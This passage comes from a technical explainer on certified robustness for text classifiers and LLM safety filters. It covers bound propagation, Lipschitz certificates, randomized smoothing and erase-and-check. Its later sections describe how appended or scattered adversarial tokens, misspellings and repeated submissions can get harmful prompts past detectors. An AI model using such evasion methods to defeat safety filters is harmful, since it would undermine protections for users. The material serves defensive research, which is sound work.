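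wⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K))

The layer's output for the first word is the average of all the values with these weights.

The two-word classifier multiplied uncertain numbers only by fixed weights, but attention multiplies them by each other, because altering a word can change its query, key and value together. Suppose an entry of a query and the matching entry of a key both equal t, which lies in [−1, 1]. Their product t² lies in [0, 1], but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1].

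The softmax also loses information. Take three words with values −1, 0.5 and 2, whose scores each lie in [0, 1]. A weight is highest when its own score is 1 and the others are 0, which gives 0.576, and lowest in the opposite case, which gives 0.155. Interval bounds combine the extremes and put the output at no less than

−1 · 0.576 + 0.5 · 0.155 + 2 · 0.155 = −0.188

But those three weights add up to 0.887 instead of 1, so they can't occur together. The true minimum is −0.046.

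Ataei proves that the main difficulty is the product of queries and keys. If the query is fixed, a program can compute the exact worst case for one attention head (one unit of an attention layer) in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. An exact solution is also possible if the query varies, as long as the adversary must choose each word from a list. If the query and the keys can vary freely within boxes, the problem is hard even with two words.

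### Linear relaxations and zonotopes

Linear relaxation preserves some of the dependence that intervals lose. It bounds each quantity above and below by linear functions of the input. For x − x, these functions cancel and the result is exactly 0.

A curved or bent function needs straight-line bounds. For ReLU, the line αz is never above max(0, z) for any α between 0 and 1. Apply this to the two-word comment with the constant −1, which intervals could not certify. Choosing α = 0 for h₁ and α = 1 for h₂ gives

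score ≥ 2(x₁ + x₂ − 6) − 1

The vector's entries add up to 5 for both "great" and "good", and to 2 for both "film" and "movie". So x₁ + x₂ is 7 for every version, and the score is at least 1. This bound certifies the comment and equals the true lowest score. With α = 0 for both, the bound would again be −1, so the choice of slopes can determine whether a proof succeeds.

Shi and colleagues extended linear relaxation to transformers in 2020. They bounded each product of a query entry q and a key entry k by a plane. If q lies between q_L and q_U, and k between k_L and k_U, then (q − q_L)(k_U − k) can't be negative. Multiplying it out gives

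qk ≤ k_U · q + q_L · k − q_L · k_U

and a similar plane bounds the product from below. For the softmax, they bounded the exponentials and the division by straight lines and treated what remained as another product. Everything stays linear, so the bounds can pass through the whole network.

Bonaert and colleagues (2021) used zonotopes, which represent each uncertain number as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms between −1 and 1. Suppose q = 1 + 0.5e and k = 1 − 0.5e share the noise term e. Interval arithmetic puts each number in [0.5, 1.5] and their product in [0.25, 2.25]. Multiplying the formulas gives 1 − 0.25e², which lies in [0.75, 1] because e² is between 0 and 1. A zonotope can't contain a squared term, so the method replaces e² with 0.5 + 0.5e′, where e′ is a new noise term. The range stays the same in this example, but in a deep network the new terms accumulate and the link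 between e and e′ is lost. Bonaert and colleagues designed their version, the multi-norm zonotope, to make transformer certificates faster and more precise.

### Transformer verifiers in 2026

Recent work tightens these bounds on fairly small models. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, start from the fact that a second plane bounds the same product:

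qk ≤ k_L · q + q_U · k − q_U · k_L

If q and k both lie in [0, 1], the first plane is q and the second is k. At q = 0.9 and k = 0.1, the true product is 0.09, the first plane gives 0.9, and the second gives 0.1. Shi and colleagues' method always uses the first plane. Any weighted average of the two is also a valid bound, so Liu and colleagues let an optimiser adjust the weights for each product until the proof succeeds or time runs out.

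They tested ten sentiment classifiers with up to six layers, including versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer relative of BERT, on 140 tasks each. For one-layer networks, the improvement over Shi and colleagues' method was small or absent. For six layers, the certified radius was up to 3.6 times as large, and for TinyBERT up to about 2.7 times. The extra precision raised the average time per task on six-layer classifiers of film reviews from 11 seconds to 974. A faster version that picks one of the two planes by a fixed rule took 13 seconds and made the radius up to 1.8 times as large.

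These factors are the best cases. In a smaller comparison on a three-layer network, with the size of the perturbation fixed, the optimised planes raised the lower bound on the margin by only 0.5% on average. A tighter softmax bound from other researchers raised it by 1.2%, and using both raised it by 1.6%.

The perturbations were also narrow, since only one word could change at a time and the certified radius was a distance around that word's vector. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a region may contain few meaningful words, so a radius 3.6 times as large might not cover even one more synonym. They used film-review sentences and Yelp reviews, and did not break the results down by length.

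Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) tightened the bound on the softmax step in *Vertex-Softmax*. Their method finds the true minimum of −0.046 in the example with values −1, 0.5 and 2. They proved that the minimum always occurs when the words with the lowest values have the highest scores their intervals allow and the rest have the lowest. After sorting the values, a program needs to try only K + 1 cut-off points for K words instead of 2^K combinations. No method that knows only the separate score intervals can give a tighter bound.

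Their tests used small image classifiers that treat patches of a picture as tokens. When the task was to tell handwritten zeros from ones using 16 patches, the share of correctly classified images that the method could certify rose from 20.3% to 77.8% at one size of perturbation. With all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. The method also certified fewer cases as inputs got longer. On artificial attention problems, it certified 18% of cases with 4 positions, 0.7% with 16, and none with 32 or more. The older softmax bound did no better at any length. Even a short news item has more than 32 tokens, although the models tested were not text models trained for certification.

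Ataei worked with a larger model, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. His bounds account for the dependence between a head's attention weights and its value vectors, and they were tighter than standard linear bounds on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. For small perturbations, their error shrinks with the square of the perturbation's size. But each bound covers only one head's output, under small changes to its input vectors. Certifying a classifier's label would require combining such bounds across all the heads and layers.

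### Limiting how much one edit can change the score

A different method doesn't need to enclose the perturbation set at all. It uses a limit on how fast the network's output can change. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, survey the underlying theory. A function f is K-Lipschitz if, for all inputs u and v,

|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ K · d(u, v)

where d is the distance between the inputs. The smallest such K is the Lipschitz constant.

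For a text classifier, take f to be the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. The label stays the same as long as the margin is above 0. If one edit can change the margin by at most G, then k edits can change it by at most kG. The certified radius is therefore at least

margin / G, rounded down

With a margin of 2.3 and G = 1, no two edits can change the label. A single run of the network gives the margin, and G can be computed in advance from the weights.

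This approach suits edit distance, which interval bounds handle badly. Interval bounds require every allowed text to have the same length, so they don't directly cover insertions and deletions. Substitutions are also a problem without a synonym list, because if any character can replace any other at any position, the boxes contain every text of that length.

In *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) solved this for convolutional networks that read text one character at a time. Their method, LipsLev, first bounds how much a single edit can change the network's input, which is a sequence of character vectors. Inserting or deleting a character adds or removes one vector, and a substitution swaps one vector for another, so the change is at most the length of the longest vector or the greatest distance between two vectors, whichever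 is larger. LipsLev then uses the weights of each later layer to calculate how much that layer can magnify a change, and multiplies the first bound by all these factors to get G.

The product of the layers' constants can be much larger than the network's true constant. If one layer multiplies x by 10 and leaves y alone, and the next multiplies y by 10 and leaves x alone, each has a constant of 10. The product is 100, but the two layers together magnify any change by a factor of only 10. Overestimating a single layer's constant also makes the product too large. Luo and colleagues found that earlier work had given the sigmoid function a constant of 1, when the correct value is ¼. Using 1 would make a certificate's radius a quarter of what it should be, before rounding.

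Ordinary training produces networks with a very large G. One ordinary network that Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained on film-review sentences had a validation accuracy of 87.2%, but its G was 129 and its certified accuracy was 0%. They then divided each layer's output by that layer's factor during training, which keeps G at 1 or below. Certified accuracy rose to 7.2%, but validation accuracy fell to 66.6%. Always choosing the more common label would have scored 55.7%.

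The results were better on AG-News, a collection of short news items in four categories. The network with the highest accuracy on unaltered test items, 74.80%, had these results on the same 1,000 items, averaged over three training runs:

| Character edits allowed | Certified accuracy | Robust accuracy, all versions checked | Accuracy under a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.80% | 62.07% | 62.20% |
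| 2 | 13.93% | too slow to compute | 46.47% |

At one edit, the certificates covered about five-eighths of the items that the network classified robustly. At two edits, the true share of robustly classified items is between 13.93% and 46.47%. Certification took about a hundredth of a second per item, compared with 29 seconds to check every one-edit version. An interval method adapted to insertions and deletions took 32 seconds and certified 29.10%. On full-length film reviews, intervals certified up to 61.5% at one edit, and LipsLev at most 31.4%. But the interval method was slower than checking every version, so it had no practical use there.

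Certified items were longer on average, at 259 characters compared with 228 for the rest. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that changing one character usually matters less in a longer text.

The gain in speed came with a large loss of accuracy. Huang and colleagues' ordinary character-level network scored 89.5% on AG-News, almost 15 points more than the LipsLev network. The radius is also measured in single-character edits, so a radius of 2 doesn't cover replacing "good" with "fine", which takes four.

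LipsLev doesn't extend to unmodified transformers. Most transformers first group characters into tokens, and changing one character can alter how a whole word is split. Standard attention also has no finite Lipschitz constant. Its scores multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, so the output can change ever faster as the input vectors grow, just as the slope of t² increases with t. For images, researchers have modified attention to give it a finite constant or computed a constant that holds only near a given input. Abad Rocamora and colleagues think it would be hard to adapt either approach to edit distance.

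## Guarantees from voting over randomly altered texts

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a smoothed classifier, which labels a text by a vote among the original classifier's labels for many randomly altered copies. If the vote is lopsided enough, a few changes to the text can't overturn it, and a short calculation gives the number of changes that are guaranteed not to change the label. Proofs that bound a network's output have to follow the arithmetic of every layer, which is hard for large transformers. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's answers, so it works even for a commercial language model whose weights are secret.

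Researchers first used the method for images, adding random noise to the pixels. For text, they have replaced words with similar ones, hidden or deleted words, and added noise to word vectors. The kind of alteration determines which of an adversary's changes the certificate covers.

### From votes to a certificate

The simplest version for text hides words. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, call it RanMASK. It replaces randomly chosen words with a mask, a marker that only shows that a word was there. BERT-type networks first learn language by guessing masked words, so they cope fairly well with such gaps. Zeng and colleagues also train the network on masked texts. The network that labels the individual copies is called the base classifier. Certifying a text takes five steps:

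1. Alter: make 1,000 copies of the text, masking a new random choice of words in each.
2. Classify: run the base classifier on every copy.
3. Count: the label with the most votes is the smoothed classifier's label.
4. Bound the vote: make 5,000 new copies, count the votes for that label, and calculate a lower confidence limit for its true share.
5. Certify: find the largest number of changed words that still leaves the label with more than half of the votes.

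The true share in step 4 is the share of all possible copies that vote for the label. If each copy of a 50-word text keeps five words, there are about 2.1 million possible copies, too many to run for every text, so the method estimates the share from a sample of 5,000. If 4,250 of those (85%) vote for the label, the true share is at least 84.1% with 95% confidence, and the certificate uses that lower figure. If all 5,000 vote for the label, the lower figure is 99.94% at the same confidence.

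The certificate therefore holds with a stated probability. At 95% confidence, about 50 of 1,000 certificates could rest on a limit that is too high. When votes are lopsided, a stricter confidence level lowers the limit only slightly. For a unanimous vote, the limit at 99.9% confidence is still 99.86%. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) used 99.9% confidence and 100,000 copies per text.

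The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so it no longer applies if someone runs the base classifier alone to save time. Strictly, it also covers only the vote over all possible random copies of a text, not a sample of them. If the correct label gets 51% of that full vote on an altered text, the certificate counts the text as safe, but a vote over 1,000 random copies would still pick the wrong label about a quarter of the time.

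### How many changed words masking can cover

Take a text of 50 words of which each copy keeps five, and suppose an adversary has changed three words. The chance that a copy hides all three is

C(47, 5) / C(50, 5) = 0.724

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. When a copy hides all the changed words, it looks the same whether it came from the original text or the altered one, so the base classifier gives it the same label. Only the other 27.6% of copies can change their vote. At worst, all of them voted for the correct label before and none of them does now. The correct label's share falls by at most 27.6 percentage points, so it keeps its majority if it started with more than 77.6%.

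| Changed words | Chance that a copy hides them all | Vote needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 80.8% | 69.2% |
| 3 | 72.4% | 77.6% |
| 4 | 64.7% | 85.3% |
| 5 | 57.7% | 92.3% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 98.7% |
| 7 | 45.4% | impossible |

With seven changed words, more than half of the copies show at least one of them, so even a unanimous vote can't guarantee the prediction. Hiding more words can raise this limit, but improving the base classifier can't. If each copy keeps only two of the 50 words, the limit rises to 14 changes, though the base classifier then has to label each copy from two words.

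Whether that is feasible depends on the task. Zeng and colleagues tested RanMASK on AG-News, a set of short news items, and SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews. The median radius in the table is the number of changed words that their method certified for at least half of the texts, counting misclassified texts as failures.

| Share of words masked | AG-News, accuracy | AG-News, median radius | SST2, accuracy | SST2, median radius |
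|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

A news item about football contains many words that indicate its topic, so a few of them are usually enough to classify it. The sentiment of a sentence, however, may depend on a single word, such as "love". If masking hides that word in most copies, most votes are guesses. At 90% masking, the SST2 classifier did no better than chance.

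A small radius is not always a defect in a sentiment classifier. A classifier certified for two changes on the sentence about the thin plot would have to call it negative even if "clever" and "fresh" replaced "thin" and "tired".

Filters for harmful texts can use a threshold other than half. Suppose a filter flags a prompt if more than 20% of its masked copies look harmful. In the 50-word example, a harmful prompt then stays flagged after seven changes if 74.6% of its copies looked harmful before the changes, and certificates are possible for up to 13 changes. But the filter also flags any harmless prompt if more than 20% of its copies look harmful.

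### A shortcut that weakens the guarantee

The radii that Zeng and colleagues report do not quite follow from this argument. To tighten the bound, they multiply the 27.6 points by β, the share of correct votes among the copies that show a changed word. This is valid if β is calculated for the words that the adversary changes. But they estimated β by averaging over randomly chosen positions, found that it was almost equal to the correct label's overall share of the vote, and used that share instead. A guarantee against three changes then requires only 69.1% of the vote.

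An adversary can choose the word whose change loses the most votes. Suppose a 50-word review contains the word "love" once, and each copy keeps five words, so 10% of copies show "love". Those copies all vote "positive", and the total positive share is 58%. The shortcut estimates the loss from one change as 10% of 58%, or 5.8 points, which leaves 52.2% and certifies the review for one change. (With 5,000 sampled copies, the lower limit still leaves about 51%.) But if the adversary replaces "love" with a misspelling that the base classifier treats as negative, all the copies that show it change their vote, the positive share drops to 48%, and the label changes.

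The proof without the shortcut requires 60% and would not have certified this review. The two conditions give the same result when the vote is unanimous, so the problem mainly affects texts with narrower majorities. The median radii of five words for AG-News and two for SST2 are therefore estimates of what the method can certify, and some of the individual certificates used to compute them may be false.

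### The worst base classifier as a knapsack problem

Subtracting the share of copies that may differ gives the best possible bound for masking, but the bound can be looser than necessary for other kinds of alteration. In the general problem Chen and colleagues describe, we know only the base classifier's share of correct votes on the original text. We must then find which of all the base classifiers with that share does worst on the altered text.

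Suppose one word is "good" in the original text and "fine" in the altered text, and the vocabulary has only two other words. In each copy, the word has a 70% chance of staying the same and a 10% chance of becoming each of the other three.

| Word in the copy | Share of the original's copies | Share of the altered text's copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 70% | 10% | 1/7 |
| One of the two other words | 20% | 20% | 1 |
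| "fine" | 10% | 70% | 7 |

Suppose the base classifier is right on 95% of the original's copies. In the worst case, these are the copies that count least for the altered text, so we assign the correct votes in order of the ratio in the last column: first to all the "good" copies (70%), then to all the copies with another word (20%), and then to half of the "fine" copies (5%). These make up 10% + 20% + 35% = 65% of the altered text's copies. The correct label keeps its majority, so the method can certify the text. If the classifier were right on only 92.9% of the original's copies, the worst-case share for the altered text would fall to 50%.

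Simple subtraction would have failed here. The two distributions differ by 60 points, and 95% minus 60 points leaves only 35%.

Finding the lowest possible vote on the altered text is a knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of fixed capacity from items that each have a weight and a value. Here the capacity is the vote on the original text, a copy's weight is its probability under the original, and its value is its probability under the altered text. The aim is to fill the bag with the lowest total value. If the base classifier can output any number between 0 and 1, copies can be split, and taking them in order of value-to-weight ratio, lowest first, gives the exact answer. If it only answers yes or no, each copy counts fully or not at all, which can make the bound tighter. For example, a text consisting of that single word has only four possible copies, and a yes-or-no classifier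 that is right on copies with a total probability of at least 95% must be right on all four.

For masking, the same procedure gives the same result as subtraction. Copies that show one of the original words that the adversary changed never arise from the altered text, so their ratio is 0, and the worst base classifier has 27.6 points of its correct votes on these copies. The rest of its correct votes are on copies with a ratio of 1. No method can improve on the 77.6% if it uses only the base classifier's share of the vote.

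### Random synonyms

*SAFER* uses smoothing against an adversary who may replace every word in a text, but only with words from a synonym list. It makes each copy of the text by replacing every word with a random choice from a longer list of similar words, which by default has up to 100 entries. The proof depends on how much these longer lists overlap. If "good" and "fine" have 98 of their 100 replacements in common, swapping one for the other changes the distribution of the copies by only 2%.

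For each word, the method compares the word's list with the list of each of its synonyms and takes the smallest overlap. It then multiplies these overlaps across all the words that the adversary may change. With ten replaceable words and an overlap of 98% for each, the product is 0.98^10, or 0.817, so the share of any label can rise or fall by at most 18.3 points. The leading label may lose that much while the second gains as much, so the lead has to be more than 36.6 points. With an overlap of 93%, the lead would have to exceed 103 points, which is impossible.

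A word and all its synonyms often have the same list. The method links words through chains of synonyms, and if a linked group has fewer than 100 members, each member's list is the whole group. Swaps within such a group don't affect the vote. For larger groups, each word's list consists of the 100 most similar members.

The length of the lists involves a trade-off, which these results for film reviews from IMDB show. The base classifier is a convolutional network.

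| Maximum length of the list | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

Longer lists overlap more, which brings certified accuracy closer to ordinary accuracy. But they also include less similar words, and with 1,000 entries the copies no longer resemble the review.

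Under the same synonym lists, the interval method of Jia and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 79.74%, so smoothing gained less than two percentage points on the same type of network. The greater advantage of smoothing is that it also works for larger networks, with a certified accuracy of 87.35% when BERT was the base classifier. An ordinary BERT was 91% accurate on unaltered reviews but only 20.1% under a search for harmful substitutions. On Amazon product reviews, smoothing a convolutional network gave a certified accuracy of just 24.92%, although this was still higher than the interval method's 14.00%.

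These certificates hold only if the adversary uses only the listed synonyms. Zeng and colleagues consider that unrealistic, since some search programs choose from 50 neighbours of each word, generate replacements with a language model, or misspell words. RanMASK covers all such changes if there are few of them, while the synonym certificate covers mild changes to every word. Under the synonym certificate, a 200-word IMDB review may be safe from 200 listed swaps but still vulnerable to a single misspelling.

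### Random deletion and edit distance

Neither certificate covers inserted words. Huang and colleagues solved this in *CERT-ED* by deleting words from the copies instead of masking them. They delete each word independently with a fixed probability p and close the gaps, so a copy that loses an inserted word shows no trace of it.

Suppose the adversary replaces r words. A copy of the altered text loses all r of them with probability p^r, and a copy of the original loses the words they replaced with the same probability. What is left is the same in both cases. The leading label can therefore lose at most 1 − p^r of the votes, and the second label can gain at most that much. Write g for the leading label's lead on the original text, as a share of all votes. The label is safe if

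g ≥ 2(1 − p^r), or equivalently p^r ≥ 1 − g/2

Insertions and removals do less damage than substitutions. If the adversary only adds r words, random deletion removes all of them from a copy with probability p^r. The result is then a random copy of the original, and we know how those copies vote. If the adversary only removes words, the altered text's copies are the copies of the original that happened to lose the same words. The table gives the conditions, with the radius for p = 90% and a lead of 90 points.

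| Changes to the certified text | Condition | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Any edits | p^r ≥ 1 − g/2 | 5 |
| Added words only | p^r ≥ 1/(1 + g) | 6 |
| Removed words only | p^r ≥ 1 − g | 21 |

Since substitution is the worst case, the first condition covers any mixture of r edits. As with masking, the radius is limited no matter how good the base classifier is. Even with a unanimous vote, p^r must be at least one half, so at a deletion rate of 90% the radius can't exceed six.

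Huang and colleagues used RoBERTa as the base classifier and tried different deletion rates. Each cell for a collection gives accuracy on unaltered texts and the median certified radius. The emails include both spam and legitimate messages.

| Deletion rate | Highest possible radius | Emails | IMDB film reviews | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 97.8% / 3 | 89.6% / 1 | 93.3% / 2 |
| 90% | 6 | 97.8% / 6 | 88.3% / 2 | 91.7% / 3 |
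| 95% | 13 | 97.8% / 10 | 85.6% / 3 | 87.8% / 3 |
| 99% | 68 | 84.2% / 25 | 68.0% / 6 | 25.1% / 0 |

For emails, the median radius reached the maximum those rates allow at deletion rates of 80% and 90%, so the deletion rate limited the certificates. Raising the rate to 95% increased the median radius to ten without reducing accuracy. At 99%, a typical email of 228 words has about two words left in each copy, yet voting still classified 84% of emails correctly. AG-News items average only 38 words, so at that rate most copies are empty and the classifier has to guess among four categories. Film reviews are about as long as the emails, but their certified radii are much smaller because sentiment often depends on a few words.

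Deletion did better than RanMASK's masking on longer texts. On satirical and genuine news articles averaging 385 words, with 95% of words deleted or masked, deletion had an accuracy of 92.1% and a median radius of eight edits, compared with 90.1% and seven substitutions for masking. A radius of eight edits also covers far more texts than a radius of eight substitutions. At equal certified accuracy, the sets of texts certified by deletion were up to 10^10 times as large as those certified by masking.

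Masking did better on AG-News at a rate of 90%, with an accuracy of 92.4% and a median radius of four. Masks preserve a text's length and the positions of its visible words, which Huang and colleagues think matter more in short texts.

These methods require a lot of computing. Certifying one film review meant running the base classifier on 5,000 copies, which took 3.3 seconds on a powerful graphics processor with deletion and 13.3 seconds with masking. Deletion is faster because the copies are shorter. Someone who only needs a label can use fewer copies, but each label still requires many runs of the network instead of one.

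### Shuffled positions and noisy word vectors

*Text-CRS* covers insertions and deletions in another way. Zhang and colleagues treat every edit as a combination of moving words to new positions and changing the vectors that represent them. They then add a different kind of randomness for each type of edit. For synonym swaps, they replace words with random synonyms, choosing closer ones more often. For reordering, they shuffle words within groups. For insertions, they shuffle all the words and add random noise to their vectors, and for deletions, they shuffle the words and blank out some of them.

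The best reported certified accuracies for BERT on IMDB reviews were high: 89.6% for synonym swaps, 92.4% for reordering, 90.8% for insertions and 91.4% for deletions. An ordinary BERT was 91.5% accurate on unaltered reviews. However, the certified figures were reported without a radius. Zhang and colleagues also plotted certified accuracy against the radius and found that it declines and then drops abruptly to zero, so the insertion figure does not mean that 90.8% of reviews can withstand any given number of inserted words.

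For positions, the radius limits the total distance that all the words together may move, rather than the number of edits. Suppose a text fills all 50 positions in the network's input, and the adversary deletes the first word. The other 49 words each move one place forward, and the empty slot moves 49 places to the end, for a total of 98. With the shuffling that Zhang and colleagues use, the radius can't exceed the number of positions, which is 50, so the certificate doesn't cover even this single deletion. Huang and colleagues show that the same problem arises for any full-length text of more than two words.

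A deletion near the end moves fewer words and may be within the radius, so the certificates do cover some edits. For insertions, they also limit how far the inserted word's vector may be from that of the word it displaces. Zhang and colleagues estimate that with a radius of 2, their BERT classifier could withstand about 53% of random insertions drawn from the five nearest words, and about 11% of those drawn from the 50 nearest. The guarantee does not cover an adversary who can insert any word, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the certified radius against such insertions is zero.

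The four methods thus prove different things, and their percentages don't form a ranking.

| Method | Changes that the certificate covers | Result for IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFER* | Any number of swaps from fixed synonym lists | Certified accuracy of 87.35% |
| RanMASK, as tested by Huang and colleagues | A limited number of words replaced by anything | Accuracy of 86.9%, median radius of 2 |
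| CERT-ED | A limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions | Accuracy of 88.3%, median radius of 2 |
| Text-CRS | Limited total movement of words and limited change in their vectors | Certified accuracy of 89.6% to 92.4%, no radius stated |

### Why searches flatter a randomized classifier

The upper bound from a search for harmful changes is especially loose when the classifier is random, but developers may be tempted to rely on it because it looks better than the small certified radii.

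Zeng and colleagues, for example, tested RanMASK with two ways of combining the copies, counting votes and averaging the base classifier's numerical scores, at the same masking rate. On AG-News, accuracy under three search programs was 11 to 12 points higher with voting, for instance 55.1% instead of 42.7%. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that voting can mislead programs guided by small differences in score, so part of the apparent gain comes from the searches working less well.

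Computing time can have the same effect. Huang and colleagues stopped any search that reached ten minutes and counted the text as robust. On the long news articles, every search by a program that inserts and replaces words timed out against the two smoothed classifiers, so their accuracy under attack was the same as on unaltered articles, at 93.2% for deletion and 91.2% for masking. On AG-News, masking seemed more robust than deletion under this program, at 77.3% to 67.9%. But the program made an average of only 4,253 queries per text to the slower masking classifier, compared with 8,891 to the deletion classifier, so it tested masking less thoroughly.

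For language models, there is a wide gap between the robustness estimated by searching for attacks and the robustness that can be proved. Chen and colleagues measured robustness of more than 60%, a figure they doubt, against an adversary who could append 20 tokens to a harmful prompt. That many tokens can turn the request into a harmless one.

Their certified radii are much smaller. They smoothed a safety detector based on OpenAI's GPT-4o by replacing tokens with random ones, and tested it on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. The average certified radius was 2.02 tokens when replacements could occur anywhere in the prompt. For a detector based on Meta's Llama-3-8B, it was 6.41 tokens, but the adversary could replace tokens only within a padded region set aside for a suffix. Because the allowed changes differed, these figures don't show that the Llama detector is more robust.

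A radius for harmful prompts also has to be read together with the false-alarm rate. A detector that labeled every altered copy harmful would produce unanimous votes, and so the largest radius the method allows, but it would also block every harmless prompt. Both averages are also far below 20 tokens. Nobody knows whether the detectors withstand the wide range of changes between what Chen and colleagues could prove and what their search could break.

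## Guarantees from checking shortened versions of a prompt

The voting methods could guarantee a harmful-prompt detector against changes to only two to six tokens on average. A method called erase-and-check can cover 20 or more tokens because its guarantee applies only to tokens that the adversary adds and protects only the label "harmful".

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes erase-and-check, a method that can use any program that labels prompts as harmful or harmless as its filter. It runs the filter on the prompt and on versions of it with up to d tokens erased. It flags the prompt if the filter flags any one of them, whereas a vote would require the filter to flag a certain share.

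### The proof

Suppose the filter flags "How can I sell counterfeit watches". An adversary appends three irrelevant words, and the filter passes the result. With d = 4, and counting words as tokens, erase-and-check runs the filter on five texts:

| Words erased | Text | Filter's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | How can I sell counterfeit watches lovely green teapot | harmless |
| 1 | How can I sell counterfeit watches lovely green | harmless |
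| 2 | How can I sell counterfeit watches lovely | harmless |
| 3 | How can I sell counterfeit watches | harmful |
| 4 | How can I sell counterfeit | harmless |

The fourth text is the original request, so erase-and-check flags the altered prompt. The general proof takes two lines:

1. If the adversary appended at most d tokens to a prompt P, erasing exactly those tokens gives back P, so P is among the texts that the filter checks.
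2. If the filter flags P, it flags at least one of these texts, so erase-and-check flags the altered prompt.

The proof does not depend on which tokens the adversary chose or how the filter works. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 suffixes of 20 tokens, and 21 checks cover them all.

Averaging over harmful prompts gives

worst-case detection rate of erase-and-check ≥ detection rate of the filter on unaltered harmful prompts

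Testing erase-and-check on unaltered prompts therefore gives a lower bound on its performance over the whole perturbation set. The same test gives only an upper bound for an ordinary classifier, which checks the altered prompt but not the original. One of the filters that Kumar and colleagues used flagged every unaltered harmful prompt in their test, but none after a search program had added 12 tokens to each. Erase-and-check with the same filter and d = 12 would be guaranteed to flag all the altered prompts.

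The lower bound is the filter's detection rate on unaltered prompts, which can be below erase-and-check's rate on the same prompts. Suppose the filter misses a prompt but flags it once the last five tokens are erased. With d = 20, erase-and-check flags the unaltered prompt. If an adversary appends 16 tokens, reaching the flagged version takes 21 erasures, one more than d allows, so the prompt may get through.

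### How firm the guaranteed rate is

Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. The first was Llama 2, a language model from Meta, instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful". It flagged 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. The second was DistilBERT, a smaller, faster version of BERT, which they trained on 400 of those requests and 400 harmless prompts. It flagged all of the remaining 120 harmful requests. The guaranteed detection rates are therefore 92% for Llama 2 and 100% for DistilBERT, whatever the value of d.

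Both figures are estimates from samples. By the rule of three, a filter that misses none of 120 prompts may still miss up to 2.5% of prompts from the same source. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) note in *JailbreakBench* that many collections of harmful requests contain duplicates, and duplicates in a test set weaken the claim further. For Llama 2, the margin of error from using only 520 prompts is about 2.3 percentage points either way. Kumar and colleagues ran the model 60,000 times and put the error below one point, but that covers only the randomness in the model's answers to these 520 prompts.

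Llama 2's randomness also changes what the guarantee means. When a filter can give different answers to the same prompt, the proof shows that checking shortened versions is at least as likely to flag the altered prompt as the filter alone is to flag the original. If that chance is 92% for a particular prompt, someone who submits it repeatedly may eventually get it through.

The guaranteed rate also falls on requests that the filter detects less reliably. For example, erase-and-check built on Qwen3Guard-8B would have had a guaranteed rate of about 90% on the public prompts in Young's tests but about a third on the new ones.

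### Suffixes, insertions and scattered tokens

The same proof works wherever the added tokens are, as long as the original prompt is among the versions checked. Kumar and colleagues consider three cases. In one, suffix mode, the adversary adds tokens only at the end, so the filter checks the full prompt and d shortened versions, d + 1 texts in total.

In insertion mode, the adversary adds one unbroken block anywhere, so the method has to erase every possible block of up to d tokens. A prompt of n tokens has n − j + 1 blocks of length j. Adding these up for lengths 1 to d, plus the full prompt, gives

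1 + nd − d(d − 1)/2

checks when n is larger than d. Allowing k separate blocks raises the number to the order of (nd)^k.

In infusion mode, the added tokens can be scattered through the prompt, and the method has to erase every set of up to d tokens. This takes

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

checks. For a prompt that is 40 tokens long when it reaches the filter, the numbers are:

| Most tokens erased (d) | Suffix | Insertion | Infusion |
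|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 118 | 10,701 |
| 6 | 7 | 226 | about 4.6 million |
| 20 | 21 | 611 | about 6 × 10^11 |

The guaranteed detection rate is the same throughout the table, and only the computing time and the number of false alarms change. Kumar and colleagues knew of no existing attack that needed the infusion mode but included it in case one appeared.

### Results on harmless prompts

The certificate does not cover harmless prompts, so Kumar and colleagues measured how many erase-and-check lets through. They had ChatGPT write 520 harmless prompts, such as a request to describe the life of Marie Curie. With Llama 2 as the filter and suffixes of up to 20 tokens, 94% passed in the paper's first version and 97% in the 2024 version. With DistilBERT as the filter, 98% of 120 test prompts passed.

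DistilBERT was up to 20 times as fast as Llama 2 in suffix mode and up to 40 times as fast in insertion mode, which made longer additions practical. These are its results on the 120 harmless prompts:

| Added text | Most tokens erased | Harmless prompts passed | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block anywhere | 10 | 98.3% | 0.28 |
| One block anywhere | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 |
| Scattered tokens | 2 | 100% | 0.32 |
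| Scattered tokens | 4 | 100% | 4.59 |
| Scattered tokens | 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 |

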